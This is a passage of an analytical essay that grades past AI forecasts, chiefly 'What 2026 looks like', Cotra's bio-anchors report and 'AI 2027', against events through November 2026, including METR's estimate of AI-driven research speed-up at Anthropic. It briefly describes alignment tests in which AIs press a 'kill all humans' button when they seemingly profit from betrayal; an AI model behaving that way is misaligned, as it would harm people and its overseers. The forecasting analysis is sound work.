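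Scaling alone doesn't imply any of that. Someone could have believed in 2021 that bigger models would keep improving and still have expected them to answer straight away. Indeed, the scaling bet on its own suggests that companies would simply keep making models bigger, whereas Kokotajlo had them stall in 2024 and look for something else. His timing was slightly late, because reasoning models were already taking off in 2024. (One of the claims that o3-mini failed to find in the story, according to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, was the one about notes to self, even though o3-mini works by writing such notes.)

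Cooperating model calls, which Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, build on the same idea. His example from 2022 was an assistant asked to buy a USB stick. Some model calls would work out what you wanted and pass the job to a "smart buyer" skill, which would search the web, compare prices and reviews, and make the purchase. Another skill might build you a website. In his scenario, these systems do impressive things by 2024 but fail too often to be relied on for most tasks, then become useful in 2026.

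When Collier asked him in Asterisk whether people were already working on this in 2021, he couldn't remember. He said he had just taken the existing technology and asked what the obvious next step was. If that step was obvious to people who worked with language models, the claim deserves less credit than a general reader gives it. But it is still a separate claim from scaling, because bigger models could have remained too unreliable for one call to depend on another.

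Kokotajlo's prediction of tests for treachery relied on an assumption about people. He assumed that AI safety researchers would get access to strong models, ask them directly whether they were aligned, and set up situations in which an AI could apparently profit from betraying someone. He also assumed that the results would depend too much on the setup to settle anything. In his story, some AIs press a "kill all humans" button in one experiment, refuse to press it in another, and explain in yet another that Islam is true.

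Kokotajlo told Collier that his scenario's claim about Islam was a kind of control group. If researchers can get an AI to argue for a particular religion, they can probably get it to say anything, so getting it to press a "kill all humans" button proves little. He later tried to get ChatGPT to argue for a religion and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. Collier agreed that there were many such experiments in 2025, followed by arguments about what they meant. Kokotajlo knew this research community well, which made its behaviour easier for him to predict. His prediction of these experiments follows from scaling only in the weak sense that the models had to be good enough to be worth testing.

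This sorting allows a rough estimate that counts premises instead of claims. If the scaling bet counts once, the table has eight premises, five right and three wrong. With the same factors as before, 1.3 for a right premise and 0.7 for a wrong one, a reader who starts at 20% ends at 24%. If the chip factories are left out, because Kokotajlo considers those claims too vague to judge, the reader ends at 31%. The close match with the results for r of 0.3 and 0.1 is a coincidence, since another grader would divide up the premises differently and might choose other claims. But both approaches suggest that the record is worth more than one separate test and far fewer than 35.

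### Agents and Diplomacy

Kokotajlo was right that AI agents would arrive around 2025 but wrong about how. He expected someone to combine two lines of research. One had produced strong game-playing AIs during the 2010s through reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. These AIs could pursue a goal over many moves but had no information about the wider world. The other had produced language models, which contained a lot of information about the world but didn't pursue goals for long.

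In *What 2026 looks like*, the combination happens through Diplomacy, a game whose negotiations give a language model an obvious place to start. Developers make a large pretrained model one component of a bigger system and train the whole system to win. They also have it play against people so that it doesn't learn tricks that work only against other AIs, and they build an attractive website that draws a million gamers. In 2026, developers train bigger models on more games, and the same technology finally produces assistants that can do paid work.

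Companies did combine the two lines of research, but they mostly didn't use games. Kokotajlo said in Asterisk that he had been "totally wrong" about this part. Companies built custom training environments of mathematics problems, coding problems and research tasks on the web. These tasks are closer to the work that customers pay for, and a program can often check the answers.

An AI, Meta's Cicero, did learn to play Diplomacy well, but that was in 2022, three years before the date in the story, and it didn't lead to general-purpose agents. As Kokotajlo remembers it, Cicero matched human players only while they didn't know it was an AI, because its developers thought anyone who knew could talk it into giving up everything it had.

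The claim is better graded in parts, with hits for the agents and for combining reinforcement learning with language models, and a miss for training on games. Grading it only on whether agents arrived on time would hide the mistake about games, which led to others. Kokotajlo thought assistants would play video games with their users partly because he thought they would learn from games. In a comment on Spicer's evaluation in early 2025, he said he would mainly change his predictions for 2025 and 2026 by putting less emphasis on games, both as a product and as a way of training.

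The correct premise here was the fairly broad one that reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained language model would produce something that could act, whether it trained on board games or on code. That was a good insight, and it doesn't follow from scaling alone. But because the premise is broad, a correct date for an outcome is weak evidence that the author understood how it would happen. This matters most when a scenario uses the same mechanism to predict what happens next.

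### Cotra's report as a comparison

Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how much the scaling bet can predict without the rest of Kokotajlo's story. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work, had asked her to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She finished the work in 2020, a year before Kokotajlo's story, and posted it as *Draft report on AI timelines*.

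As Epoch AI explains, her central assumption was that computing power is a key bottleneck to AI progress, so she could turn the question of when AI will transform the world into a question about FLOP. She first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, using several comparisons with biology. One was the computation a human brain does, adjusted for how far ahead the AI would need to plan. Another was the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, where nematode worms account for so much of the total that she ignored all other animals. She then took a weighted average of these "biological anchors".

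Then she estimated how quickly effective compute would grow by multiplying the growth rates of companies' spending, the FLOP each dollar buys, and how much algorithms get out of each FLOP. AI should arrive when effective compute reaches the required level. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

Alexander revisited the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and found that most of it had held up remarkably well. Cotra had been right that progress would come from computing power. She was also close on spending and the cost of hardware, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Even the strange anchors had done little harm, because dropping every anchor except a human brain that plans over hours to days barely changes the date.

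The exception was algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30% a year. The later Epoch AI estimate that Alexander used was about 200%, meaning that algorithms became three times as efficient each year rather than 1.3 times. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while her model implied 3.6-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 140,000 and the second by about 600.

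Alexander says the gap was a factor of about a trillion. Constant growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in about 22 years, and 10.7-fold in about 12. The full models are more complicated, but their forecasts shift by a similar amount. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Croxton put Epoch AI's newer numbers into Davidson's version in 2025, he got 2030.

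Cotra's mistake wasn't careless. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody could optimise directly for a goal that no one had yet reached. But even without that adjustment, efficiency would improve by only about 68% a year. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching an old image classifier was an easy one.

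The 200% figure has problems too, although they don't help Cotra. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates for language models, which imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, an efficiency gain of about three or four times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the computation needed to match an existing AI's ability falls. It finds a reduction of 16 or 60 times a year, depending on how the results are averaged, and the author expects about 20 times over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200. A single number for algorithmic progress is hard to pin down, but 30% looks far too low on any of these measures.

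Alexander's verdict on Cotra's 2050s date depends on current opinion, since AGI hasn't arrived and he was comparing her date with other people's forecasts. Her forecasts of growth rates can be checked against measurements. She was right on two of the three main rates and badly wrong on the third, which determined the date. Giving every claim in her report equal weight would have produced a good hit rate, even though the headline date was probably about twenty years off. The same could be true of Kokotajlo's story, because a hit rate of 54% doesn't show whether the claims that matter most for the ending were correct.

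Some of Cotra's critics saw the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her complicated model depended on one or two numbers. He mainly attacked her assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned algorithms almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety lab Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values instead of ranges for important quantities. He also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, but he had two more years of data than she did. Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to AI arriving as early as most forecasters now expect.

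### Two people with the same premise

In a note to the 2025 section of *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that he was basically using Cotra's forecast, except that he expected hardware costs and algorithms to improve about 50% faster in the near term and companies to spend a bit less. Yet his median date for AGI at the time was around 2029, more than twenty years before hers. The scaling bet therefore doesn't determine the dates, which is one of the better replies to the objection.

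But he also underestimated algorithmic progress. In his scenario, training a giant model in 2025 takes a tenth of the computation it would have taken in 2020, an improvement of about 58% a year. At 200% a year, it would take less than a two-hundredth. His error was smaller than Cotra's and in the same direction, and it may partly explain why Spicer found his predictions too pessimistic about what AI could do.

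Kokotajlo's success up to 2026 didn't come from an accurate model of AI progress, which he mostly didn't need. He was asking what companies, users and researchers would do with somewhat better language models, and an error in the growth rate changed the answers only a little. Cotra was asking when growth would reach a distant threshold, so the same kind of error compounded for decades. Kokotajlo deserves credit for asking questions he could answer, but that is a different skill from knowing how fast AI will improve, which a forecaster needs before readers can trust a scenario's later dates.

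Another good reply from his supporters is that choosing the right premise was the hard part. If most people in 2021 thought scaling would stop producing gains, it is odd to dismiss his hits because they all followed from the belief that it wouldn't. A forecaster who is right once against majority opinion may deserve more trust than one who makes ten safe predictions.

Bayes' rule gives some idea of how much more. The factor for a correct choice can't be larger than 1 divided by the share of informed peers who made the same choice. If a fifth of them shared the scaling bet, the limit is 5, which would take the reader from 20% to 56%. That is a large change for a single judgement, and reaching it requires assuming that anyone with real foresight was certain to make the bet. If half of them shared it, the limit is 2 and the reader gets to 33% at most.

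Nobody has a good count of how many informed people believed in scaling in 2021. Among the general public, and probably among academics, it was a minority view. At OpenAI and Anthropic it was close to the company strategy, and Kokotajlo's friends there thought his story seemed about right. So he gets more credit for the bet if you compare him with the average AI commentator than with the people building the models.

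A forecaster could also be right about the pace without betting on scaling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, distrusted Cotra's whole approach and expected some new method to overtake it. He argued that AI would come sooner than the 2050s, either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because people would find something better. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the new method hasn't appeared, but that Yudkowsky's reasoning was basically right.

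Kokotajlo puts his exact dates down partly to luck, and he wouldn't have needed much. The steps he lists (text prediction, text generation, chain of thought, agents) make three transitions in the five years from 2022 to 2026. Someone who knew the order, and assumed that no two would fall in the same year, would have only ten ways to arrange them. If the real dates were 2022, 2024 and 2025, a random pick would be exactly right one time in ten, and nine of the ten arrangements would have every transition within a year of its real date. It was harder to foresee in 2021 that all three would happen by 2026.

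## How the scenarios of 2024–2026 have scored so far

Spicer graded Kokotajlo's 2021 story after the dates of most of its events had passed. Current scenarios have to be graded while they are still unfolding, and so far the grades have varied widely. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. In August it raised the estimate to 70 to 90%. In November several of the same people concluded that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on the measure most important to their story.

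### Working out a pace multiplier

The pace multiplier for a metric is the real speed divided by the story's speed. For a level that both the story and the world have reached, it equals the time the story took to get there divided by the time the world took.

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, which is roughly 0.4 times the predicted pace (2.5 divided by 6). Lifland later gave the *AI 2027* team's own figure as 44%.

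The AI Futures Project can use an overall multiplier to adjust the dates in the rest of its scenario. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff, meaning the climb from full automation of coding to superintelligence, spans 2027, or months 21 to 33 after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from month 32 (December 2027) to month 51 (mid-2029). The AI Futures Project got the same dates, then moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects training compute and hiring to grow more slowly in the coming years.

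### The February 2026 grade

The 65% is an average of very different results:

| Metric | In the story | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
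| Size of the largest training run | Growing | Probably no bigger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Rising from early 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the story began |

AI's benchmark score rose surprisingly little, gaining 2.5 points to reach 74.5%, when the scenario predicted a gain of 13. If the scenario's score rose steadily, it passed 74.5% about a fifth of the way to mid-2025, so the multiplier for this metric is only about 0.2.

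The score for time horizons depends on the choice of forecast. The length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the *AI 2027* team's April 2025 model. But the graph the team published with *AI 2027* contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and actual growth was 0.66 times the pace of that curve. To its credit, the team mentioned both figures, but a reader who relied on the graph in 2025 could fairly use the lower one.

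The score also depends on how the AI Futures Project averaged its 15 quantitative predictions. Seven of them were about compute, which was mostly on pace, and averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred to average by category, which gives 58 to 66%, because it thinks compute is a weaker indicator of progress than direct measures of what AI can do. That reason is sensible, and the choice made the team's own forecast look worse. But using 84% instead of 65% would move the start of the stretched takeoff seven months earlier, to May 2027.

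The team also graded the predictions in the prose, and thought most were on pace. The story described the AI agents of mid-2025 as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, which was about right. It put its leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, whereas the team thinks the real gap among the top American companies was 0 to 2 months. The team couldn't decide whether the story was right that chatbots would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but the prediction excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and users had provoked some of this.

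These grades come from the scenario's own team, which has a stake in how they look. The team was open about some of the weaknesses, acknowledging that its paragraph on how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when published. But one reader pointed out that the team never named the company it considered to be in the lead, which makes a lead of 0 to 2 months hard to check. An independent tracker followed 53 of the scenario's predictions and by spring 2026 counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and the rest as still emerging or too early to test. The tracker also found that predictions about dangers were coming true sooner than predictions about capabilities. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finding unknown security flaws by itself about a year before the equivalent model in the scenario.

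### Newman's objection to the average

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued that the 65% average obscured the most important measure, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. The ending of *AI 2027* depends on this uplift, and by the team's own estimate it was at only 17%. He thought the average mostly reflected things further from real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

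In the comments, Kokotajlo said the 17% figure was low because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in April 2025. Lowering the start of the curve without changing its slope lowers the whole curve, so the figure doesn't mean that progress ran at 17% of the expected speed. Lifland added that uplift, unlike the other metrics, can't be observed directly and is more of an educated guess.

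The two readings lead to very different dates. By February 2026, ten months after publication, uplift had reached roughly the level the story gives for its second month. If the world is moving at 17% of the story's pace, the story's January 2027 events will happen in 2035. If it is moving at the story's pace but started about eight months behind, they will happen in September 2027. Kokotajlo's explanation implies the second reading, which is plausible, but in February nobody had good enough data on uplift to confirm how fast it was growing. METR's controlled trial of early-2025 coding tools had found that the tools slowed developers down, while Anthropic's staff put their own coding speed-up at a median of 2x.

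Newman accepted the correction, edited his post, and said he should have contacted the authors before publishing. He was still right that the average gives little weight to the measure the rest of the story depends on.

He had also noted that revenue was at 80% of the prediction. Lifland explained that the 80% averaged the grades for revenue and valuation. Valuation was at 44%, so revenue must have been at about 116%. By the time of the exchange, in spring 2026, revenue was even further ahead, and valuations were close to the $1 trillion the story gives for April. By August the team's figure for overall pace had risen to between 70 and 90%, according to the AI Futures Project.

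### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Better evidence on uplift arrived in November and suggested the opposite. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

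The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

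Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would mean the headline number is too high.

The METR team guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs of AI doing so.

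Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

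There are still some reasons to trust the evaluators. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR was also willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Still, the team acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

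### Five months ahead

Five days later, the *AI 2027* team responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They read METR's figures as a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI alone, which matches 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8, or about 1.74). In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up overall progress that much until about April 2027, so they judged the real world to be five months ahead of the scenario.

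Whether it is ahead at all depends on where in METR's range the truth lies. The story has AI making algorithmic research 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026. If algorithms account for about half of overall progress, as *AI 2027* estimates, overall progress in the story is then about 1.45 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's various estimates compare with that as follows, if AI is responsible for 80% of each:

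| Estimated speed-up | Part due to AI | Against the story's 1.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.23 | Behind |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.31 | Behind |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 1.67 | Ahead |
| 2 (METR's headline) | 1.74 | Ahead |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.41 | Far ahead |

The 1.45 figure is rough, and it would be lower if algorithms account for less than half of progress. METR's best guess is still well above it, but values METR would not have found surprising are not.

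The authors had not expected this. In August their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them. For someone who fully trusted that 4%, METR's finding would have to be 24 times more likely in a world with such a speed-up than in one without it just to bring the odds to even. The finding is an estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3, and most of the support for it is secret, so it probably isn't that strong. In effect, the authors decided that the model was wrong. They listed several possible reasons, but their very preliminary analysis reached no firm conclusion about which was right.

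They then forecast when companies would have a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simple extrapolations of different trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also took the old model's simulated histories and discarded every one that didn't match METR's estimate, which left a median date of February 2027. This last result deserves less weight, because it comes from the fastest few per cent of runs of a model that had just failed a test.

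### Doubts about how much AI contributed

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer largely agreeing with METR but later became uncomfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to give them more compute. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

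He also doubts what staff report about themselves. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October the figure was 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, found that they fit METR's estimate surprisingly well. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material. She reasoned that doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, that requires 4 to 9 times as much research labour, and probably around 10 times by now, because the easier ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

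Tadepalli calculated that making every researcher n times faster is worth roughly as much as having n² times as many researchers. A speed-up of 7 is therefore worth 49 times the staff, so Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI. He suspects that its researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep the newest AI, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3.

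That comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI asked about going back from the newest models to GPT-5.2, which is already useful, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributes. But his point about experiment compute is a good one, and outsiders can't settle it without the redacted evidence. If half of the acceleration came from extra computing power, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.4, and reality would be roughly level with the story.

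### The authors' forecasts, April 2025 to November 2026

The team's forecasts have changed about as much as its grades. The table shows median dates, except in the last row. The Automated Coder is the earlier milestone, when AI takes over coding, and AGI is defined as in *AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031 |
| August 2025 | AGI at the end of 2029 | |
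| January 2026 | AGI at the end of 2030, Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AGI in November 2028, Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

The first reversal came in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project moved its dates about a year and a half earlier. The time horizons of new models had kept growing quickly, and Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder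 would need from three years to one. That last change moved the date because he reinterpreted the time-horizon measure, without any new measurement.

By August, Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI had slipped from 2027 to 2028, though his median had moved earlier, and he gave AGI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, according to figures a reader quoted to him in the comments on the AI Futures Project update. In November, the authors' estimates for the same event ranged from 35% to 65%.

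Lifland changed his forecast the most. In August he gave even odds that companies would have an Automated Coder by January 2030. In November he thought they would probably have a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, by the end of 2027. His forecast moved at least two years earlier in under three months, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason. All of these forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. The authors want companies to slow it, so they have an interest in people taking the early dates seriously.

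### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's essays have had at least three graders, none of whom worked with him. Nathan Delisle checked the arithmetic in June 2025, a year after publication. Jamie Harris evaluated the full range of claims in March 2026. Then, in June 2026, the author of the two-year scorecard gave eight claims a verdict each:

| Claim | Verdict in mid-2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Models outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
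| Training compute and algorithms each improve by half an order of magnitude a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of his projections |
| Open models fade, and secret methods give the US a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government runs an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion happens between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
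| Superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The second verdict is based on Delisle's audit, which found the pace roughly right, though individual models landed up to half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) above or below the trend. At Aschenbrenner's rate of tenfold a year, that gap is six months of progress, which is small over a decade but large when the forecast is for 2027.

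The essay was most wrong about open models. By mid-2026 Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4, which anyone can download, were about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones and far cheaper. Much of the essay's policy advice is about locking down model weights and algorithms to keep them from China, but if a nearly equal model is free to download a few months later, secrecy gains little more than a short delay. One reader objected that open models were still far enough behind for the arms race to matter, and the scorecard's author conceded that the miss wasn't huge. In the discussion of Harris's evaluation, another reader saw no sign of the arms race at all, while a third thought Chinese companies looked much more competitive than in 2024. Harris then added a section on China, which the first version had neglected.

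The clearest miss Harris found was in revenue, which was at most $60 billion in March, well short of the $100 billion Aschenbrenner forecast for mid-2026. After a reader replied that missing by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially with several months left, Harris softened the wording.

Given later figures, "clearest miss" was too harsh a verdict on Aschenbrenner's revenue sketch, and "a little slow" would be fairer. In the spring, Newman put revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic alone at around $60 billion, before counting Google, Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models or other companies. At 2025's growth rate, $60 billion becomes $100 billion in about four months. So if the sketch covers the whole industry, Aschenbrenner was probably off by a few months at most. Growth has been uneven. In October TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections,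 according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). But by then Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, as Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so a shortfall at one company is weak evidence about the industry total.

The evidence on the claim about AI researchers has also changed since June, when the scorecard's author wrote that nobody had demonstrated AI doing research from start to finish. AI has since proved major theorems with little human help. The claim should still be graded "open", though, because METR found in October that AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training alone, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on those parts.

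Two of these graders relied heavily on AI. Harris supplied the prompts and the framing, Claude did most of the analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised it in two rounds. The scorecard also used Claude to gather evidence and draft the text, and its author runs a website that tracks the grades, so has an interest in attracting visitors. Claude's maker is one of the companies whose progress is being graded. None of the grades looks slanted as a result, and the least favourable ones came from the same process, but this is a reason to check the evidence as well as the verdicts.

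### "AI as Normal Technology"

Nobody appears to have graded Narayanan and Kapoor's essay claim by claim, and the *AI 2027* team could reasonably object. An essay that forecasts slow change is unlikely to be proved wrong in any one year. Because this one isn't a dated story, a strict grader would have to pick out the claims that events could contradict.

Revenue is the best evidence against the view that AI will change the economy only over decades. Kokotajlo and Lifland both argued on Second Thoughts that anecdotes about companies struggling to use AI should count for little next to such rapid growth in sales. Newman thought the revenue was extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for what the models seem able to do. He argued that if benchmark scores were a good guide to usefulness, AI should already be having a much bigger effect. He saw the difference as a sign of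 the kind of friction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

A study that Ars Technica reported in October supports the essay on one important kind of work. According to AI Forecast Ledger, the study found that AI coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human reviewers couldn't keep up. If that is true of programming, where AI is strongest and firms have adopted it fastest, adaptation is probably slower elsewhere. The claim is a partial hit for now, since adoption has been faster than the essay suggested, though its effects have taken longer to appear than benchmark scores would have led people to expect.

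The second claim is that impressive scores won't carry over easily to real work. Newman made a version of this one of three conditions for counting the normal-technology view as a win, along with slow adoption and the absence of radically superhuman abilities. METR's findings don't settle the claim, since they concern tasks with clear answers, and the team was unsure how far they apply to messier ones. One of Newman's readers objected that all three conditions could hold and AI still wouldn't be a normal technology. That is a fair criticism of the conditions, because a view compatible with such a wide range of outcomes deserves little credit when one of them occurs.

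Narayanan and Kapoor took a clearer risk by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A tournament could settle the forecasting claim. But the prediction has no deadline, and the word "meaningfully" leaves them some room to dispute the result.

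The essay's expectation of gradual progress in AI itself has fared worst this year. If METR is even roughly right, one leading company doubled its pace of progress within a year, mostly by using AI. This doesn't undermine the essay's argument that AI's effects will be slow, but it makes self-improvement harder to treat as a distant possibility.

In a joint essay in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor tried to find out where they disagree. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also expected AI to score close to the maximum on most existing benchmarks before long, while possibly still failing at mundane tasks. If that is right, most of what has happened since 2025 fits both accounts. Newman concluded that the two views hardly diverge before strong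 AGI. Lifland disagreed, and thought careful observers would find a good deal of evidence before then, though perhaps nothing conclusive. Uplift is the obvious place to look for such evidence because the two accounts differ on it most, but it is also the quantity outsiders are least able to observe.

### A grade that lasted nine months

In February, uplift was the furthest behind of the *AI 2027* metrics, progressing at 0.17 times the scenario's pace. In November, 19 months after publication, the team judged it to be five months ahead. That put uplift at the level the scenario predicted for month 24, a pace multiplier of about 1.26.

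Some of that change is probably real, since Anthropic's models improved a great deal over the year. But METR dates the start of the faster progress to October 2025, four months before the team graded uplift at 17%. METR thinks factors other than AI explain part of the early acceleration, so the February grade may have been less wrong than it now looks. Still, the team based that grade on a trial of older tools, a staff survey and guesswork, and the November grade on benchmark scores, secret evidence and a different kind of guesswork. Some of the difference between the grades may therefore come from the change in method.

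Readers disagreed about how to respond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new dates moved in the right direction, but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He suspected that many people were belatedly correcting for things they should have noticed months earlier. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives some support for this. It scores various groups of forecasters, including Todd himself, against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts came closer, and mostly only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, by a small margin. Tadepalli thinks people updated too quickly on a single report. Both views could be right if forecasters were too slow for a year and then moved too far in a week.

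The ranges matter to anyone using these grades. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, but he put a 10% chance on it arriving by January 2027 and another 10% on it arriving after April 2030. An Automated Coder in 2027 is well inside that range, so the November news contradicted his model of the speed-up much more than it contradicted his forecast. Someone who used February's 65% figure to move the takeoff to mid-2028 was relying on one number when the same page gave 84% as a plausible alternative.

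In February, the AI Futures Project also guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. Because so much of METR's evidence is still secret, that guess has held up better than any of the multipliers.

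## Which kinds of claim have proved most and least reliable

A pace multiplier or an overall hit rate averages over different kinds of claim. *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 story, was close on what companies would spend to train a model but far off on how AI would affect politics. The table sorts claims from the earlier and current scenarios into eight kinds, with one success and one failure for each. Claims come from *What 2026 looks like* unless the table names another scenario.

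| Kind of claim | A hit | A miss | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money and compute | Revenue covers training costs in 2023 | The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Most reliable, usually within a factor of four |
| Form and order of capabilities | Reasoning and agents follow chatbots | Agents learn by playing games | Good on the order, weaker on the mechanism |
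| Exact dates | Assistants do paid work in 2026 | AI matches experts at Diplomacy in 2025 (it took until only 2022) | Often a year or more out |
| Physical construction | Compute grows roughly on schedule in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Too fast on chip factories |
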